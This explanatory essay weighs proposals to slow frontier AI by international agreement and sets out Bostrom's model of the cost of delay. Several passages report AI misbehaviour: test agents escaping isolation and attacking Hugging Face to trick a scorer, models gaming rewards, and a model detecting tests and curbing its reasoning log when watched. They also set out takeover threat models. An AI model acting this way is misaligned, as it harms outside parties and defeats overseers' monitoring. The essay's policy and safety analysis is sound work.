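# Slow, careful international agreements on advanced AI: the case for them, their cost in delayed benefits, and how governments have responded

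## What slowing AI by agreement means

To slow AI by agreement, governments would accept common limits on how fast the most capable AI systems may advance. At present each company largely sets its own pace. In some proposals companies make the first promises and states join later; in others states negotiate a treaty from the start. Both kinds are responses to competition. A company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and the field advances almost as fast without it. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes this problem. Countries are in much the same position, so most of these proposals reach beyond national law.

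### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building their successors. It includes the newest models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but not a program that only plays chess, however well it plays. A model that counts as frontier AI this year may be ordinary in two years, so anyone who writes a rule about frontier AI has to specify which systems count and how that will change over time.

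Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI. It matters to such agreements mostly because it is physical, so inspectors can find a large data centre far more easily than an idea or a file.

In its full sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems design and build their own successors with no human taking part. People in the industry also use the phrase more loosely. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses it for the growing share of AI development that AI carries out. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement in this sense has already started across the industry. But an engineer who lets a model write her code still decides what to build, and she can still stop. The worry is that as people stop taking part, each generation of systems will produce the next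 one faster than anybody can examine it.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. There is no standard test for it, and definitions vary. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on the risks of AI, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). Some lawmakers use a much lower threshold, as in the American bill described below.

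Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent a standard method for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, described the extreme case, which he calls an AI takeover, in a series of lectures in November 2026. In his account, AI systems pursue goals and make the decisions, and a president who wanted to stop them would have about as much success as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. People outside AI research share the concern. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt cites a December 2025 warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that the worst case could be a "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control".

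### Four policies

People who want to slow AI down disagree about what a company should be allowed to do once it has finished a strong model and owns the chips to train a stronger one.

Under pacing, a company may keep developing its model, but no faster than safety work and oversight can keep up. If outside evaluators need four months to check that the finished model behaves as its makers intend, the company waits four months before continuing. Amodei, who holds this position, says pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and he expects progress to still seem fast. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was calling a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

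A pause is a temporary stop to advances in frontier capability, with the intention of restarting. Our company could keep selling its current model, but it could not train the stronger one until the pause ended. In the best-known request for a pause, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked AI laboratories in 2023 to stop for at least six months, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit, which falls short of offering to stop first.

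The third policy is a ban until conditions are met. The company may train stronger models until the next one would be superintelligent, and must then stop until the conditions hold. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for such a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and strong public buy-in. More than 71,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the modern field. Stuart Russell, another prominent AI researcher who signed, told the institute that this was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. He has a point, because a ban that can be lifted is close to a licence for which nobody yet qualifies. But the statement includes no measure of consensus or buy-in, and if nobody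 can tell when the conditions hold, the ban could become permanent by default.

A permanent ban would forbid our company from ever building the superintelligent model, whatever safety researchers later discover, unless legislators repealed the law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed such a ban. Their bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has safety rules in place, so it combines two of the four policies.

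*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The bill would therefore ban a system that only equals people. A ban using the Future of Life Institute's definition would allow the same system, because it does not outperform all humans. So two people who both say they want to ban superintelligence can disagree about whether a particular model should exist.

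Opinion polls also obscure the difference between the two bans. The institute published a US survey with its statement and reported that 64% of Americans did not want superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% would allow it after confirmation that people can control it. The 64% is apparently the sum of the two. It is a fair measure of opposition to building superintelligence now, but it combines two groups of similar size that disagree about whether to ever build it.

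Supporters of pacing and supporters of a ban disagree about what extra time can achieve. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide prohibition, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slower development would still lead to superintelligence, and that slowing down by itself would do nothing about the threat of extinction. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two, well spent on research, could greatly reduce the danger. Miotti's objection loses most of its force if the research can succeed in that time, but otherwise pacing only postpones the problem.

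### Two meanings of "slow"

The word "slow" is ambiguous, and a person can want an agreement that is slow in one sense but not the other. It can mean that the agreement makes AI advance less quickly, or that negotiators build the agreement gradually, starting with a small commitment and adding larger ones after the first has held.

Miotti wants AI development stopped short of superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in Persuasion in June 2026, he urges governments to pursue an international ban urgently because he believes the time to act is running out. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona who wants both a pause and a ban, also wants quick action. She said in November that "it can't wait until 2027", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

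A government can also negotiate slowly and carefully with a rival while its own companies develop AI at full speed. In September 2026 the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline would be a modest channel that the two countries might build on later, but it would not limit anyone's training runs. At the same time, President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight at home.

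Some positions fall in between. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing (quoted in Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder notes in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Someone could sign the letter believing that it is too early to slow down but that the world should have the means to do so.

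Slow negotiation can also get in the way of slowing AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down his forest. If AI advances fast enough, an agreement that takes many years to negotiate may arrive after the systems it was supposed to govern. A common answer among people who want both kinds of slowness is to slow AI a little early on, so that negotiators have time.

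### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a slowdown made little sense. He writes that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, and that studying them for dangerous behaviour was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By his account, models then went in four years from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as confirming that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". Amodei writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it now helps to build its own successors.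 Amodei, a company head, and Miotti, a campaigner, both argue for restrictions, so their statements are not neutral measurements. But Amodei also has a commercial reason not to want limits, since he sells these systems.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. OpenAI had cut them off from the internet and, for the most part, from each other. The agents turned an internal server for software packages into a message board, used flaws in the same server to reach the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found about 1,200 agents and some 70,000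 messages on the board, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had already found a way to produce the answers to their exercises. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. The attack did not help them, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), because the company's own version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to beat. One OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related server failure in early July did not know what it meant. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible.

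OpenAI stopped the test runs and locked away the model that had driven the attack, so by the definition given earlier this was not a loss of control, or at least not a lasting one. The damage was small, but people were alarmed that the agents went unnoticed for so long and that no human had told them to attack anybody. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote of "pacing capabilities when needed". Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's machinery and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. He gives no calculation, so this is best read as an informed guess. Christiano sees in the incident nearly the whole course of an attempted takeover, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

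### Who wants to slow down

Advocates include researchers such as Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Christiano. Christiano thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50%, though he stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion. Among organizations, the Future of Life Institute gathers signatures, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted a treaty, and ControlAI takes draft legislation to politicians. The scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* lays out a slowdown that lasts until 2040.

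Some of the people who build frontier AI also support pacing its development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that he agreed with Amodei on the need to pace the frontier, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Company heads have interests here that academics and campaigners do not. Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when he wrote. These interests don't make his argument wrong, but they help explain why company heads tend to favour pacing over a ban, which would rule out a product that several of them openly intend to build.

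Many advocates of slowing AI also expect large benefits from it. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of an illness that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. Bengio expects advanced AI to help solve major global problems. Miotti calls AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness, and the Future of Life Institute's statement opens with the prospect of "unprecedented health and prosperity".

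They disagree about where the benefits will come from. The institute and many of its signatories expect them from AI tools that people can control and that solve particular problems, such as those in medicine, so they think a ban on superintelligence would sacrifice few benefits. The actor Stephen Fry, who signed, sees "simply no need" to pursue superintelligence in order to get the most out of AI. Amodei expects much of the good to come from the powerful general systems that his company is building. If he is right, every year of delay would postpone those benefits, and some of the people harmed by the wait are already ill.

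## The argument for slowing down, premise by premise

People who would accept that cost mostly rely on one argument. It has four premises:

1. AI systems are gaining capability faster than people are learning to make them safe.
2. Researchers can turn extra time into safety.
3. The harm could be irreversible, while a delay would only postpone most of the benefits.
4. Competition prevents any single company or country from taking the extra time alone.

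Therefore states should agree to slow down.

The argument depends on all four premises. For example, if researchers could not use the extra time, a slowdown would only postpone the danger.

### Capability is growing faster than safety

The best measurement of how fast AI is advancing comes from a single company, Anthropic. METR, one of the two groups that examined the Hugging Face attack, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmark tests had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress in one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. It attributed about 80%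 of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR considers this figure very uncertain. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Christiano relied on other evidence in the Hinton Lectures, which he gave in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He cited a Center for AI Safety benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person about 10 hours. A year earlier AI systems did fewer than 2% of the jobs acceptably, and by his account they now do about 40%, as Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports. He also said that the advances AI brought to mathematics in October exceeded those of the previous decade, and asked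 what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. Machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute, but it attracts far more investment. He saw "really no evidence" that progress would slow by itself within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

Nobody has a comparable index for safety, so the evidence there is mostly of methods starting to fail. Developers train models by rewarding high scores, and Christiano argues that this produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano helped invent the method of rewarding a model for answers that people prefer, and he expects it to "probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety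 researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes two further problems that researchers had when they tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. It also wrote much less in its reasoning log when the researchers told it that somebody was reading the log. The researchers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

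Few people are working on better methods. Hinton guesses that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes into making it safer, as Malay Mail's *'Like a car with no steering wheel'* (2026) reports. According to Reed (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, thinks that the leading companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

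A sceptic can answer that the premise compares two speeds, and that METR has measured the first badly and nobody has measured the second. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster. METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish stressed METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI models,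 goes further in Schneider, Lambert and Sun's *ModelTalk* and argues that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

Even the bottom of METR's range would mean that progress has sped up. The difficulty of measuring safety is itself a reason for concern if companies release models anyway. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research part of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. All this is good evidence that safety work is behind. The evidence that it is falling further behind is weaker, because it is mainly about capabilities.

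### Why Christiano would slow down now

Christiano's estimates of the risk cover different scenarios and time periods, and his one-year estimate has not been stable. The 50% he gave in the lectures applies only if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes the real figure is much lower, since he doesn't think they will take the very fastest route, but he said that the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, Infobae reports. By November his one-year estimate had more than doubled. He said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that on the current path there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. Zvi (2026) quotes both figures in *On Dwarkesh Patel's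 November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

Christiano's case for slowing down now depends less on the numbers than on what would happen if a company tried to stop later. If a company finds next year that its newest model is dangerous and holds it back for six months, it has to keep the model and the techniques behind it secret throughout. He thinks that security at the leading companies is too weak for this, and that there is a good chance somebody would steal the model or it would leak. Whoever got it would have no reason to wait, and the company would be in a close race against somebody less careful.

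The company would also have to notice the danger. Christiano doubts that today's methods of risk assessment and oversight are mature enough to catch it in time. By then the world may depend on AI so heavily that anyone who switches it off is vulnerable to those who don't. The AI systems might also disrupt efforts to agree on a shutdown.

So he wants developers to build ways to slow or stop development while the models are still weak enough that a theft or a missed warning would not be fatal. Zvi summarizes this as pausing progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) are ready.

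### What makes extra time useful

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario, argues that a year of delay is worth only as much as the safety work people do in it, while other supporters of a slowdown tend to count the years. It identifies three things that matter more than the number of years, including how much safety research people can get done, in part by using AI systems, and whether they are studying the kinds of system they will eventually have to control.

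The third is whether developers can accept the "safety tax", meaning the extra cost or lost performance of a safer design. Today's leading models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. A model that reasoned in long strings of numbers might be more efficient but much harder for people to monitor. A company that refuses the efficient design on its own loses ground to rivals that adopt it. If all of them refuse it under an agreement, they can use more compute to reach the same capability, and nobody falls behind. Without that agreement, a delay of the same length would not reduce the disadvantage to a company that chose the safer design alone.

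One member of the team guesses that the chance of a great future is 95% after a well-run ten-year slowdown, 50% after ten years of uniform limits on compute with no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. By his estimates, the well-run slowdown raises the chance by 45 percentage points over the cruder one, which raises it by only 30 over no slowdown. He also thinks a slowdown that starts too early or is badly run can do harm, because it can use up the political will for a later one and let chips pile up that would make a renewed race faster.

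An old objection to slowing down is that safety researchers need frontier systems to study. This objection was strong in 2023, when, by Amodei's account, models were too primitive to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. A decade of safety research before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, would probably have been mostly useless for today's models. Irving expects another break, a "phase shift", when models pass human intelligence. If he is right, lessons from weaker systems may not apply to those models.

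The objection is weaker now because current models already misbehave in ways that matter. They cheat, they recognise tests, and in July a group of them attacked an outside company. Rodriguez points out that researchers could go on studying existing models even if companies stopped building stronger ones tomorrow. Several of the measures Christiano wants, including better security at the companies and more competent oversight, don't require a stronger model. So the objection counts mainly against a long stop at a low level of capability. It supports moving up in steps and studying each new system before building the next, which is close to what Amodei means by pacing. But under that approach, somebody must still build the first system beyond the phase shift to study it.

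AI systems may also turn out to be better at capability research than at safety research. Zvi mentions in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If that pattern holds, letting models advance so that they can help with safety could leave safety research further behind capability research.

More research doesn't guarantee a solution either. Christiano runs the Alignment Research Center, which is working on a backup plan in case today's methods fail, and he puts the plan's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit. Not everyone who wants a slowdown wants the extra time spent on alignment. Stephen Casper, a professor who does want one, told the podcast host Liron Shapira that he would prefer less alignment research. He worries more about a handful of companies holding very powerful AI than about a rogue superintelligence, and he thinks extra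 time would be useful for producing regulation.

### Irreversible harm and postponed benefits

*Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026) gives three reasons why the harm from superintelligence could be hard to undo. Such a system could kill or impoverish billions of people quickly, it could be very different from earlier models, and people could not easily alter it after it had spread. The combination is worse than any one alone, because people can usually learn from a slow disaster while it is happening, and from a fast one if the next system resembles the last.

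Most of the benefits of superintelligence will still be available if it is built later, but losing control of it cannot be undone. Waiting therefore has what economists call *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until you know more.

A decision tree with invented numbers shows when this matters. The choice is whether to build a powerful new system now or wait. The system has an 80% chance of being safe and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A safe system is worth 100 if built now and 95 if built after a delay. A catastrophe is worth 0, and a world that keeps only today's AI is worth 40. The last column is the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

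| Choice | System would be safe (80%) | System would be dangerous (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Wait, then build only if research finds it safe | 95 | 40 | 84 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 95 | 0 | 76 |
| Build now, in a world that could undo the harm | 100 | 40 | 88 |

Waiting scores 4 points higher than building now if research correctly shows whether the system is safe, and 4 points lower if research gives no answer. With these numbers, research has to catch a dangerous system more than half the time for waiting to be better, assuming it never labels a safe system dangerous. Even with perfect research, building now would be better if the chance of catastrophe were below about 11%, and the two choices would tie if the delay took away 10 points instead of 5.

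The 5 points are an average, and people would bear the delay unequally. Someone who dies of cancer during the wait loses the benefits altogether, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence starts from that loss.

The last row of the table describes the world that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think we live in or could live in. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit much from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses and public institutions to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and so to have time to correct those mistakes.

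They therefore recommend resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from failures, for example through stronger cyber defences. They oppose policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because a single failure could then do more damage. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turns out to be normal. In the table, resilience raises the value of the bad outcome from 0 to 40, which makes building now the best choice.

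There is good evidence that adoption will be slow. According to Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about Demis Hassabis, thinks the AI frontier is moving extremely fast but the "rollout is going to take a while" because companies have to work out how to reorganise.

Slow adoption gives less protection against accidents inside the companies that build the systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased, and the company used them in research without having to wait for customers. A hospital that takes ten years to buy diagnostic software protects its patients from bad diagnoses, but not from a model that escapes from a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the damage in July was small and that people contained it, which is what resilience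 is supposed to achieve. Christiano thinks people might not be able to contain a similar incident with a much stronger model.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed the disagreement. In November 2025 they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly escapes human control. The two groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until much stronger general systems exist, and that such systems would not be normal if they arrived soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to accelerate AI research. Their remaining disagreement is largely about how soon the stronger systems will come, and METR's findings are evidence for an earlier date.

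### Why nobody slows down alone

A company that holds back a model for a week gives its rivals a week to win its customers, investors and best researchers. Rodriguez reports that in 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework under which it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. According to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that even developers who are truly worried fear slowing down because others could move ahead.

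Yet OpenAI did slow down alone, pausing its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 to tighten security and run more tests on Astra. Zvi thinks people worry too little about theft and far too much about rivals simply catching up, even if the top companies paused for a substantial period. So the premise is too strong. A leading developer can wait for weeks and perhaps months, but probably not for the years that some safety plans require. A country with a foreign rival has a similar problem.

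Even if only an agreement could provide that time, states may not be able to reach one. Jeremie Harris co-founded Gladstone AI, a firm that has assessed AI risks for the US government. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he told Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He added that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not exist today. But he expects the American and Chinese leaders to negotiate directly after an AI incident that kills many people, and he wants the tools for checking and enforcing a deal to be ready by then. His objection to a formal treaty now doesn't refute any of the four premises.

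### Where supporters of a ban and of pacing disagree

Supporters and opponents of slowing down agree that safety work lags behind AI development, that a catastrophe could be permanent, and that competition makes restraint difficult. They disagree most about how likely a catastrophe is and what researchers can learn while development continues.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks that if anyone builds superintelligence, everybody on Earth will most likely die. He told Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, that developers grow AI systems more than they build them. An automatic process adjusts trillions of numbers until the machine can hold a conversation. If the machine threatens a reporter, nobody can find the line of code responsible because none exists. *The Problem*, an essay from MIRI, holds that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, and calls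 for an "aggressive policy response". On this view, studying each system before building the next works only until somebody builds one that is too dangerous to study. Advocates of this pacing think researchers can learn enough before that point, or at least recognise when they have reached it.

The same decision tree gives the two camps different defaults. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 20% should still build if their research teaches them nothing. Above 60%, building now is worth less than the 40 points of keeping today's AI, so people should build only after somebody has shown that the system is safe. Much of the disagreement between the camps is about who has the burden of proof. The default also affects how long each camp is willing to wait for evidence. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now "instead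 of waiting for another warning shot".

Some opponents of superintelligence have a further objection that no safety research would remove. In *AI #197*, Zvi argues that nobody has a good plan even for a superintelligence that does what its makers intend, because there would be very strong pressure to hand it control of the future. A pacing advocate who learned that alignment was solved would probably want to go ahead, but someone who shares Zvi's worry would still want to know who, or what, would be in charge afterwards.

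## What a delay costs the people now alive

The 5 points deducted for a delay in the decision tree above were only an illustration. About 170,000 people die every day, and in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) measures how many years of life people now alive would lose to a delay. He argues that they should accept a great deal of danger to avoid that loss, at least if only people who already exist count.

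### The surgery analogy

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation. Opponents of superintelligence sometimes compare building it to Russian roulette, which he thinks is misleading because someone who refuses to play roulette goes home safe, while everybody alive today is going to die of something. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a risk of death that is small on any one day but adds up. The operation could kill her, but if it works she gains many years in better health. Whether she should have it, and when, depends on how much risk she can tolerate, how much she values distant years, and whether a more skilful surgeon will soon be available. In the analogy, safety research produces the better surgeon.

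The calculation counts only people who already exist, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might be born later, and Bostrom left that analysis for future work. He also set aside considerations he calls "arcane", such as the moral status of digital minds.

### Now or never

The simplest version of Bostrom's model compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which Bostrom calculates by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. If that risk never rose with age, people would live for another 1/0.0007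 years on average, or roughly 1,400.

A failed launch kills everybody at once. If x is the probability of failure, launching raises average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below about 97%. Even at 97%, the average person could expect 42 more years, slightly more than the 40 she has now.

The 97% depends on how many years superintelligence would add to the average life. If it added only 20, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%. The figure also depends on how much people value years that are centuries away. In later versions of the model, Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3%, meaning that people value each year about 3% less than the year before. By his formulas, the 40 years are then worth about 18 of today's years and the 1,400 about 33, so the tolerable risk falls to 44%. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and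 the 97% is best read as an extreme result from a simple model.

### When waiting pays

A government or company could also wait a year while researchers reduce the risk, then launch. Counting survivors gives a simple rule for when waiting is worthwhile.

Suppose that 1% of a group of 100 people die each year, and that an AI system has a 20% chance of killing everybody when it is launched. Launching today leaves 80 of them alive on average. After a year's wait, one person has died, and launching at the same risk leaves an average of 79.2 alive, or 0.8 fewer. To make up for that, research has to cut the risk by about 0.8 percentage points during the year.

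Let m be the yearly death rate, p the risk of catastrophe, and S the share of today's people who are still alive at launch. The share who survive the launch is S × (1 − p). Each year of waiting lowers that share by S × m(1 − p) because some people die before launch, and raises it by S times any fall in p. Waiting therefore increases the share who survive as long as p falls by more than m(1 − p) a year. The table shows the minimum fall required, in percentage points a year.

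| Yearly death rate (m) | Risk 5% | Risk 20% | Risk 50% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (roughly a healthy young adult) | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2.5% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10% (someone seriously ill) | 9.5 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |

Waiting does more harm to people now alive if the death rate is higher, but less if launching advanced AI is riskier, because most of the people who die during the wait would then have died in the launch anyway.

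This rule ignores the ordinary years that people live while they wait. Bostrom's formula includes them, which lowers every threshold slightly, by 0.07 points if the prize is 1,400 years. He also assumes that research shrinks the risk by a constant fraction each year. With progress of 10% a year, for example, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The best moment to launch is then when the risk has fallen to

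(m − m₁) / (m + r)

where m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch and r is the continuous rate at which research shrinks the risk (about 10.5% for progress of 10% a year). Bostrom sets m at 2.5%, because a constant death rate of one in 40 gives people 40 more years on average. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly safety progress | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
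|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, and if research is very slow, people die during the wait while the survivors become hardly any safer. The waits also end long before the risk is gone. In the 8-month case, the AI still has an 18.6% chance of killing everybody when it is launched.

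Some of these waits are probably too short even by the model's own standards. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. A constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right life expectancy but puts too many of the deaths in the early years, since most people alive today are young and their death rates will rise as they age. For a delay of less than a decade, 1% is more accurate. Using 1% lowers the acceptable risk at launch from 18.6% to about 8% and lengthens the best wait from 8 months to more than 8 years.

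Bostrom's own refinements change the wait less. With a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, the basic model gives a wait of 9.4 years. Discounting the future at 3% lengthens it to 11.3 years, because discounting reduces the value of the distant benefits but not the danger of dying soon. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait drops to 6.7 years. Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it, which suggests they value the first extra decades more than later ones. Including this preference raises the wait to 8.4 years. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with advice not to fixate on the specific numbers, which is sensible given how much a more realistic death rate changes them.

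### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, people could launch superintelligence today. A later version splits the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until somebody has a system capable enough to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause before using it at full scale. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly through the first phase and then pausing.

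His reason is that researchers learn faster from the real system than from its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the safety work. In his scenarios, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then at 25% a year for one year, at 5% or 10% for five more, and at 2% from then on.

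At these rates, a pause at the start of the second phase reduces the risk far more than an equally long pause before it. If the risk is 20%, the first 0.3 years (about 3.6 months) with the finished system reduce it by 6 percentage points, while the same amount of time before the system exists, with progress of 10% a year, reduces it by about 0.6 points.

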